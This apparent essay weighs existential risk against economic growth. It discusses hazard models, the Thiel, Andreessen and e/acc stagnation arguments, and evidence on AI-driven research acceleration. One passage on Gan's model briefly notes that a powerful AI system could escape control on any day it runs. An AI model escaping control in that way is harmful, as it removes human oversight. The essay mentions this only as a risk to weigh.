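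Even when all the risk is state risk, standing still can be the better choice for a very long time if growth would first bring a long rise in the hazard. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if danger is low today and the coming peak is high. If today's technology carries a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, and reaching safety means spending 50 years at 1 percent, civilisation has a 61 percent chance of surviving the transition. A stagnant civilisation would take 5,000 years to face the same cumulative danger. By Aschenbrenner's account, faster growth in his model takes several hundred years to reduce risk overall. He replies that critics of growth stop counting too early. That is correct if the hazard later follows the path he predicts, but nobody can check a prediction about the hazard in the year 2400.

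*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a future time of perils, which begins when technology allows small groups or even individuals to kill on an unprecedented scale. A pause in science has no effect for some years, because discoveries take time to become usable technologies. A pause might therefore delay the dangerous period, but only if it started years beforehand.

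The benefit of speed also depends on keeping the lead it creates. Suppose that today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and the next decade's carries 0.2 percent. If a burst of investment brings the later technology forward by a year, and growth then slows until the world is back on its old schedule, people will have spent one extra year at 0.2 percent instead of 0.1. That raises the total risk, though the same burst would have lowered it if the later technology had been safer. Only an acceleration that gets the world through the whole dangerous range sooner has the benefit the formula describes.

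Finally, some safety measures need calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves over time, however fast technology advances. The yearly hazard is A divided by (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows with time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. The example is artificial, but treaties, trained inspectors and trust between governments all take years to build, and extra computing power or money may not speed this up by much.

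### What the model implies for AI

In a 2025 conference presentation of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave three conditions under which someone who wants only to minimise the total risk should prefer faster AI development:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board, so that hurrying AI amounts to hurrying everything.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
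- Governments will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

They added that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI use or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. Someone could accept the whole model and still support a ban on AI systems that design viruses.

The second condition is a problem for accelerationists because one of the presentation's examples of transition risk, "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact", is close to what advocates of a pause fear most. Building AI sooner does not reduce that danger. It can only reduce the state risk from other sources, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and only if AI quickly leads to good defences against them. If that state risk is 0.1 percent a year, getting the defences a year earlier would avoid about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Transformative AI could also arrive before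 governments are willing to pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is raising the risk, the increase in safety spending may never come.

AI also creates its own state risk, because a powerful system can escape control on any day it runs. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates this from the danger of training each stronger model. Slowing down lengthens the time spent with dangerous models without changing the danger of training each new one. A full pause stops the training of stronger models, but existing models stay in use. Delay looks poor if only these two effects are counted, but Gan also includes a stock of safety knowledge, which researchers build up over time and which reduces the danger from every later model.

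That addition can reverse the conclusion about delay. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models along the original path. If safety research is only just effective enough for this plan to keep monthly risk under a set ceiling and meet a deadline, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model in which a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 39 percent, not counting the danger during the year of waiting.

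Nobody has observed any of these quantities. Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides very little, waiting achieves almost nothing. But time in these models brings both exposure to danger and an opportunity to prepare, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic formula includes only the exposure.

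### Does zero growth breed conflict?

A separate argument is that stagnation would increase the yearly hazard itself by setting people against each other. Peter Thiel has argued that politics becomes zero-sum without economic growth, because one group can then gain only at another's expense. If a plateau raised the yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, the chance of surviving a century of stagnation would fall from 90.5 to 86.1 percent.

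The economist Benjamin Friedman made the fullest historical case that stagnation is dangerous in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He looked at the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and argued that rising living standards usually made people more tolerant and more committed to democracy, while stagnation had the opposite effect. He acknowledged a large exception in the United States, where the Great Depression led to the New Deal and a broader sense of shared obligation, whereas in Germany it helped bring the Nazis to power. The effect of hard times evidently depends on a country's institutions, so Friedman's pattern is at best a tendency.

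There is some statistical evidence that economic shocks cause civil wars. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied data from 41 African countries for 1981 to 1999. Because wars also damage economies, they used changes in rainfall, which wars don't affect, to isolate the effect of growth on conflict. They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later disputed their treatment of the rainfall data and found no link between rainfall and conflict in more recent figures. In any case, a failed harvest in a poor farming country is very different from incomes levelling off over a century in a rich world. Japan has stayed peaceful and democratic despite slow economic growth since the early 1990s.

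Growth may itself be a cause of wars between great powers. The notes to What We Owe The Future summarise research on power transitions, in which a rising state catches up with the dominant one. Some estimates of how often these transitions lead to conflict run as high as 50 percent, though they vary with the data and methods. Transitions happen because countries grow at different rates, so if growth stopped everywhere, their ranking would change less. Growth has also made war more destructive. The historian Ian Morris estimates that humanity's capacity to wage war increased 50 to 100 times over the twentieth century.

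However, a fixed ranking of world powers might not be peaceful. Some researchers think the danger comes from rivals being equally strong, not from one catching up with the other. If global economic growth stopped when two superpowers were equally strong, they could stay that way for centuries. Trade might restrain them, but scholars disagree about how much economic interdependence reduces the risk of war.

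The absence of a great-power war since 1945, during decades of rapid growth, is weak evidence that growth keeps the peace. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that if the chance of a major war were a constant 2 percent a year, there would still be about a one in four chance of seventy years passing without one. Nuclear deterrence, which has existed for almost the whole period, may also explain the peace. The case that sudden economic collapse can lead to violence is fairly good, but the evidence does not establish that a rich country with steady income is more likely to go to war.

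## The stagnation story in Silicon Valley

Two Americans made stagnation a topic in the technology industry in 2011, and neither proposed AI as the solution. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a short book, *The Great Stagnation*, that the typical American family's income had grown slowly since about 1973. He thought the country had grown rich on easy gains: free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, and the schooling of clever children who would once have stayed on the farm. By the 1970s it had used up most of them. In his view, the internet was a real advance but produced more cheap entertainment than jobs. Cowen expected growth to recover eventually and wanted scientists to have higher social status.

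Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, put more of the blame on people. In "The End of the Future", an essay for National Review, he wrote that travel had got faster for centuries until the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003. Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2011) reproduces a passage conceding that hardly anyone can judge the health of science as a whole, because mastering a single field takes half a lifetime. The forum user beisny (2011), in *a desert, and not in an enchanted forest*, quotes Thiel's suspicion that quarrels over identity had kept people from noticing the slowdown. A reply in the same thread quotes his complaint that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room.

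Concorde shows how hard it is to assign blame for stagnation. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of Concorde's possible routes. But the ban did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde flew for 27 years, and airlines still operated only 14 of the aircraft. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and nobody built a successor. President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban in June 2025, so the next decade or two may show how much it mattered.

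In a 2015 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Cowen asked Thiel which number would show that the stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on what people chose to do. He hoped that information technology would spread into the "world of atoms", meaning physical industry, and expected a race between technology and politics once it did. This is an early form of the case for AI, but it is difficult to test because Thiel would not say what evidence would prove him wrong. Cowen gave a number in early 2025, guessing that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth because much of the economy is slow to change.

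### Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first widely used web browser and now invests in start-ups, tied stagnation directly to AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He explained his reasoning to Pethokoukis in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Andreessen says that American productivity grew about twice as fast before the late 1960s as it has since. Electronics improved quickly and became cheap, while health care, education and housing stagnated or got worse. On current trends, he says, a four-year degree will cost a million dollars and a wall-sized television will cost a hundred.

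He blames the stagnation on an elite of regulators, journalists and activists who turned against technology in the 1960s, although most of the public still likes it. He thinks software escaped their hostility because big machines frighten people and microchips are too small to notice. Calls to pause AI alarm him because they extend to software the fear that he believes stopped nuclear power.

Above all, Andreessen expects AI to save lives. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. In the manifesto's best-known line, quoted by 404 Media, he calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By January 2026 he had added falling birth rates to the argument. In the podcast *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he says that people would be panicking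 about the economy if AI had not arrived just as the supply of workers was running short.

His history is only partly right. According to a UX Tigers summary of one of his interviews, he says technology has raised productivity over the past fifty years half as fast as it did between 1940 and 1970, and a third as fast as between 1870 and 1940. The economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) puts growth in output per hour at about 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014, which roughly supports the comparison with the post-war decades. But Gordon's figure for 1870 to 1920 is only about 1.8 percent, close to the recent rate. The middle of the twentieth century looks like the exception, so the return to slower growth may not mean that anything went wrong. Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that a country can get electricity, running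 water and motor cars only once.

Andreessen took some of his vocabulary from a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared that July and offers no figures for productivity or income. It argues from thermodynamics that life captures energy and spreads, that the universe favours whatever does this best, and that markets are a form of intelligence that does it for whole civilisations. It also argues that central control suppresses the variety that adaptation depends on, so holding civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would end in catastrophic failure. It presents AI as the next step and disclaims any particular loyalty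 to biological life.

That last commitment separates e/acc from Cowen, Thiel and Andreessen, who want progress because it makes people better off. For e/acc, a future in which machines replaced humanity and spread to the stars could count as a success. One reader of the notes compared the reasoning to a doctor refusing to treat a cancer because the universe wants the patient's nutrients back. A physical tendency toward growth doesn't show that growth is good. And if physics favours growth as strongly as the notes claim, lasting stagnation should be unlikely and nobody should need to speed up progress.

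The claim about variety has more substance. The notes cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which holds that average fitness rises faster when individuals differ more in fitness. The theorem fairly describes why competing firms often beat a planning ministry. But selection works by eliminating failures while the rest carry on, as when 900 of 1,000 start-ups go bankrupt. Humanity has only one civilisation, so the theorem doesn't support a gamble that everyone could lose at once.

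### Thiel between stagnation and the world state

Thiel is much less enthusiastic about AI than Andreessen. In October 2024 he told the Hoover Institution that AI was about as important as the internet of the late 1990s. He said much the same to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, and guessed that the internet had added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. That would leave people 10 to 16 percent richer than otherwise. A gain of that size falls far short of what transformative AI would bring, and Thiel doubted that it would be enough to end the stagnation. He still wants AI because he sees almost no other source of progress. He said in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) that if there is "no other vector of growth", people would be out of their minds to refuse it.

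Even so, he has serious doubts about AI. He expects it to replace more labour than it assists, to enrich a few large companies, and to feel zero-sum to many people. This is awkward for his argument, because his main political objection to stagnation is that it makes politics zero-sum. If AI takes people's jobs while incomes barely rise, it could produce the resentment that growth was supposed to prevent.

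Thiel traces the slowdown to fear. He told The Spectator that the atomic bomb made people wonder where science was heading, and that the reaction came late, in the 1970s, as regulation, environmentalism and a general aversion to risk. In his account, tax cuts under Reagan and Thatcher, and then globalisation, hid the problem by temporarily lifting the economy. He concedes that the resulting "really lame world where nothing happens" may be harder to blow up. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, however, stagnation is more dangerous over the very long run.

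Since 2024 Thiel has spoken less about slow growth than about what fear might lead to. His reasoning, as he laid it out to the Hoover Institution, has four steps:

1. Nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI really could destroy the world.
2. The obvious remedy is a global authority strong enough to stop people from building dangerous things.
3. To stop AI, that authority would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere".
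4. A totalitarian world government would leave no outside from which anyone could overthrow it.

Thiel therefore sees the world state as a danger comparable to those it is meant to prevent, and thinks people should worry about it more because they worry about it least. In the religious terms he uses freely, the Antichrist comes to power by talking about Armageddon. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account, his long-time colleague Lonsdale highlights the same idea from the interview with Douthat, that one-world government is the default answer to every existential risk.

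Thiel gave four private lectures on this theme in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them in Rome the following March. In July 2026 he and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on it in First Things, a religious journal. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and builds a uniform system of rules. The climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky appear as his unwitting "legionnaires". Thiel was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's research institute.

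Without the theology, Thiel's worry is reasonable, but he is wrong that nobody else shares it. The term "existential catastrophe" already covers a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, and longtermists were discussing one well before his lectures. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting one at 5 percent over the next thousand years, and treated the drift towards world government as one of the main ways it could come about. The weak point in Thiel's argument is the second step, from international regulation to world government. Treaties already govern chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and they have not turned into a world government. How much surveillance a halt to AI would need is an open question, and depends on whether the most capable systems still require large data centres. A law that makes AI companies publish their safety tests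 requires no such surveillance.

First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* reports that Thiel regards calls to halt technology as symptoms of a spiritual crisis. No evidence about AI could confirm or refute this theological version of the stagnation story, and it gives his opponents no argument to answer. Lichtenberg objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed.

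### Fear or harder problems

Both investors blame the slowdown on fear and regulation, a claim that can be tested against evidence. The rival explanation is that the remaining problems are harder. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) makes this reply to Thiel, arguing that people underestimated how difficult the advances they hoped for would be.

Computer chips are the best evidence against the claim that regulation caused the stagnation. Andreessen himself names them as the field that regulators left alone, yet research productivity fell there too. The timing is also wrong, since the wider fall in research productivity goes back to the 1930s, long before the environmental laws and safety agencies of the 1970s. After 1973, productivity growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan, including in France, which kept building nuclear reactors. Part of the slowdown abroad came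 from the end of post-war catch-up growth, but American regulators can't have caused the rest.

Housing is the best evidence for the regulatory story. Building a block of flats requires no new discoveries, yet Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that output per worker in American construction was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, and that errors in the statistics could not explain the fall. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues later connected it to land-use rules, which keep projects small and so keep building firms small. Andreessen was right about construction when he told Pethokoukis that productivity in his stagnant sectors was probably falling, though he did not know whether anyone had measured it.

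Stagnation therefore probably comes from a mixture of harder problems and regulation that differs by industry. Harder problems explain most of the stagnation in chips, and regulation explains much of it in construction. Medicine is somewhere in between. Heavy regulation makes clinical trials slower and more expensive, but it does not obviously explain the falling returns to cancer trials.

How much AI can help depends on the cause of the stagnation. If problems have got harder, AI that does research helps directly by supplying the extra researchers that each further step requires. If regulation makes researchers less productive, AI can still compensate, since doubling the research effort makes up for rules that halve what each researcher achieves. But if regulation forbids the result, more research doesn't help. If a city bans tall buildings, for example, an AI that designs a better one won't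 get it built. Repealing the ban would help immediately, with or without AI.

Andreessen accepts much of this. According to UX Tigers' summary, he expects the unions, cartels and red tape that slowed the physical economy to slow AI as well, and so dismisses forecasts of overnight utopia or ruin. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation from June, he again attributes many of the biggest barriers to progress to institutions. This weakens his line about murder. If hospitals and drug regulators would take 15 years to adopt what AI discovers, a one-year pause would cause fewer deaths in the near term than if they could adopt it immediately. He can still argue that the pause delays the whole sequence by a year, but only if research is the bottleneck.

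Thiel told Douthat that Silicon Valley puts too much faith in intelligence, and that the obstacle to progress may be a society that doesn't know what to do with its clever people. If so, more intelligence from AI would not help much. His best answer to this problem is that AI is software, which people can still build without asking permission. That is a good reason to invest in AI, but it does little to show that AI will revive energy, transport or medicine.

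### Motives and consistency

The people who tell this story stand to profit from it. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio, though he doesn't think the theology is insincere. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses effective accelerationism and its rival, effective altruism, as thin philosophical cover for the industry's old impulses. This is good reason to check the investors' claims, but not to reject them. Thiel was complaining about slow progress more than a decade before the present AI boom, and the evidence that research productivity has fallen comes from economists who have no fund to promote.

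Douthat raised a more damaging point in the 2025 interview, suggesting that an Antichrist who meant to impose order on a frightened world would want the surveillance and military technology that Thiel himself finances. Thiel answered that he didn't think he was doing that. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, likewise contrast Palantir's government contracts with his theology. The problem extends beyond Thiel's investments, because capable AI could do much of the surveillance for which a world state in 1950 would have needed millions of informers. Someone who fears permanent tyranny most therefore has reason to worry about AI's arrival as well as about attempts to stop it, but Thiel says much more about the attempts.

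Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks who actually favours stagnation. Some environmentalists want rich economies to stop growing, but most critics of AI companies do not. Many who want a pause in AI welcome faster progress in vaccines, solar power and housing. In the manifesto, Andreessen treats caution about one technology as hostility to progress in general, and he told Pethokoukis that he could predict almost all of a person's politics from their opinion of nuclear power. Thiel's views are harder to sort this way. He told the Hoover Institution that if he had to score Silicon Valley's debate over AI, he would say the effective altruists were winning, although he did not count himself among the Luddites.

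The claim that nothing has moved for fifty years is also in some tension with the claim that AI is about to change everything. The two are compatible, because an invention can end a long lull, but together they put the accelerationist in a difficult position. Half a century of disappointment is a reason to doubt confident promises, including those about AI. And if AI really is different from everything since 1970, the mild record of the computer and the smartphone is little guide to how safe it will be. Thiel avoids the difficulty by expecting AI to be no bigger than the internet, but on that view restricting it would mean forgoing a modest gain, not permanent stagnation.

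### The argument in government

Some of the people who now make American technology policy come from Thiel's circle. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel funded J.D. Vance's Senate campaign. As vice-president, Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In a speech in Texas that April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and once Thiel's chief of staff, said that American progress had slowed since the 1970s. He called the stagnation a choice and blamed the rules the country had imposed on its builders.

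In Europe, the argument comes from the political centre. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that Europe faced a "slow agony" unless its productivity improved. He counted the burden of digital regulation among the causes of its weak productivity. A year later, he called for the EU to pause the rollout of its AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as those in health care and critical infrastructure, until the rules' drawbacks were better understood.

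Kratsios's history supports changing the rules for housing, power stations and drug trials, where progress has been slow and the rules are heavy. It is less relevant to AI, which has advanced quickly under very light regulation. Applying it to AI means assuming that AI rules would turn out like the rules for reactors, which depends on how legislators write them. Draghi's proposal is easier to defend because it names the provisions he wants to delay.

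Thiel's other fear also has an official counterpart. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and that the technology could not bring a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. He argued from national sovereignty and growth, without mentioning the Antichrist as Thiel does. A government can reject global governance and still regulate its own AI companies strictly.

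## Whether automated research could restart growth

A shrinking population limits research only as long as researchers are people. An AI researcher would be a program, and its owner could run another copy by renting more computer chips. If these programs did research as well as people, research effort would depend on how much computing power the world could afford, which can grow while the population shrinks.

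Automated research would complete a feedback loop between discovery and economic growth. Discoveries made by AI systems would make the economy more productive, leaving more money to spend on AI researchers. Some discoveries would also improve the AI or make chips cheaper, so each dollar would buy more and better AI researchers. The larger research force would then make further discoveries. Today the loop is incomplete because extra income pays for laboratories and salaries but does not produce more people.

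### Whether growth speeds up or fades

In the growth equation, R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of technology multiplies research effort by 2^f, where f is the strength of the feedback. R is then proportional to A^f, and the equation becomes

growth of A = c × A^(f − β)

Growth accelerates if f is above β, holds steady if the two are equal, and fades if f is below β.

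With β = 2, keeping growth steady after a doubling of technology takes four times as much research. Suppose the doubling also doubles the research budget and halves the cost of running an AI researcher. The world can then afford four times as many AI researchers, so f is 2 and growth holds steady without an increase in population. If the cost instead fell to a quarter, the number of AI researchers would rise eightfold, f would be 3, and growth would accelerate. The table starts from growth of 2 percent a year and keeps β at 2.

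| Feedback (f) | First doubling | Second doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 years | 300 years | Fades quickly |
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years | Fades slowly |
| 2 | 35 years | 35 years | Stays at 2% |
| 3 | 25 years | 12.5 years | Accelerates |

In the last row, technology would become infinite after 50 years, which is impossible. Something the equation leaves out, such as energy or the time it takes to build data centres, would limit growth before then.

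Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones derived a condition of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes it as a contest between diminishing returns, which slow research, and machines' ability to improve themselves. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, built a more detailed model in 2023 around the computing power that AI needs. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of the economy's mental work and AI that could do all of it.

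Later work by Davidson and others covers several feedback loops. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. AI also earns money, which pays for more data and for more chips to train new models and run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress accelerates if the strengths of these loops add up to more than one. Loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would each die out alone, but together they add up to 1.1, so progress would accelerate.

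In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review a dozen arguments for and against "explosive growth", which is about ten times faster than normal growth in today's richest economies. At that rate, about 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in less than three years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that number, since it comes from applying economic models to conditions that nobody has observed. They also complain that many sceptics point to a bottleneck without estimating how much it would limit growth.

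### Weak links

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, coding and data analysis and 10 spent waiting for cells to grow in an incubator. If AI did the 90 days of work instantly, the project would take 10 days, making it ten times faster. Better AI couldn't shorten it further, because AI's share of the work would already take no time. If AI did its share ten times as fast as people, the project would take 19 days, making it about five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

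Even if there is a limit to how fast one project can go, science as a whole can still speed up further, because a laboratory can buy more incubators and run a hundred projects at once. But total output is limited if the work that isn't automated needs something in fixed supply, such as the time of human experts. If scientists still have to do 10 percent of the work on every project, the same number of scientists can finish at most ten times as many projects.

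A tenfold boost would still make a large difference. With β = 2 and a fixed number of scientists, it would initially raise technological growth from 2 percent a year to 20 percent. Growth would fall back to 2 percent after about 22 years, but technology would by then be at 3.2 times its starting level. Reaching that level without the boost would take 225 years. This calculation is generous because it assumes that every discovery is put to use immediately.

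Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to the whole economy. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential, which they call weak links. A simple case of their formula is

output = 1 / (0.9/x + 0.1/y)

where x is the amount of work done on the tasks that machines perform and y is the amount done on the tasks left to people. However large x becomes, output can't exceed ten times y. By the same reasoning, if software were 2 percent of the economy, unlimited free software would make people only about 2 percent richer.

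Jones and Tonetti also find that automation produced most of America's past growth. Within a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so the economy gains whenever machines take over a task. If firms had stopped automating tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. They call this measurement "heroic", and they still label the paper preliminary.

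Their two forecasts differ widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives growth of 13 percent by 2040 for the fast scenario and objects that even this is too slow. He expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites much lower figures from the same research: output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

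Jones and Tonetti put numbers on the bottleneck, as Erdil and Besiroglu asked sceptics to do. But they base the pace of automation on the past, when each machine did one kind of job. If a single AI system could learn most jobs within a decade, the past would be a poor guide. If robots remain clumsy, or people insist on human teachers and judges, the last bottleneck tasks could stay unautomated for a very long time. Any date for a growth explosion is mostly a guess about when the hardest tasks will be automated, because historical data can't show when that will happen.

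Weak links could also cause the risks of AI to arrive years before most of its economic benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to a single link can cause serious harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Even someone confident that the benefits will come therefore has a reason to be wary of accelerating AI development.

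### The loop inside AI companies

If the loop exists, it should appear first at the companies that build AI, since they use their own systems in research. Anthropic grades AI's role in this research on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

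The index relies partly on AI to judge AI's work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Anthropic could raise its score by letting Claude lead tasks it does no faster than a person.

Measures of activity have risen much faster than measures of progress. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of new code in September. But in September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and METR did not estimate that the pace had roughly doubled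 until November.

METR's finding is the best outside evidence for the loop, though it leaves much room for doubt. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty, and concluded that growth in computing power did not explain it. The tests behind the estimate favour tasks with easily checked answers, so they may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, making the later pace look fast by comparison.

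Forty-five times as much code alongside perhaps twice the progress is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, although lines of code are a poor measure of work. Human review of Claude's code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say how much (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

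A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't prove that AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. If the number is above one, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below one, they die away. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, if large amounts of money and chips are coming from outside, and the number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration.

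Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to that point while holding computing power fixed. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so after efficiency doubles, research effort also has to double to keep progress at the same rate.
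2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out at about 15 percent for each point.

The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also believe each point's effect is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

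This conclusion depends heavily on staff estimates of their own speed. Diario Popular reports that in informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Spread over 16 points, a twelvefold gain would be about 17 percent a point, just above the threshold. But the newest model has probably gained more than 16 points, which would lower the gain per point, and the most enthusiastic answers in a poll are weak evidence about a whole company. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up research by the same factor when experiments must wait for chips.

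Chips may be the tightest bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Some improvements to algorithms help only very large models, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of ways to use these improvements. Others have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed.

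The economic side of the loop relieves this shortage, and it is working at the scale of one company. Rai reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. In April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its spending on staff, excluding shares, so by value it was in effect already using more AI labour than human labour. The figures come from a document meant to attract investors, but they describe success paying for more researchers, a step in the loop that population growth used to supply.

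None of this shows that AI will speed up research in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. An AI company can tell within hours whether a change made a program run faster, but a materials scientist may need years to learn whether a new alloy resists corrosion. AI could therefore get better very quickly at mathematics, programming and improving itself without doing much for the sciences that living standards mostly depend on.

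### National productivity and scientific results

The American economy has become more productive, but the timing makes it hard to credit AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports how much output per hour rose between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the annualised rate for that quarter alone. It also reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47.

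The faster period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it includes the pandemic. Estimates for single quarters are also unreliable. The Bureau revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it is not a direct measure of new ideas.

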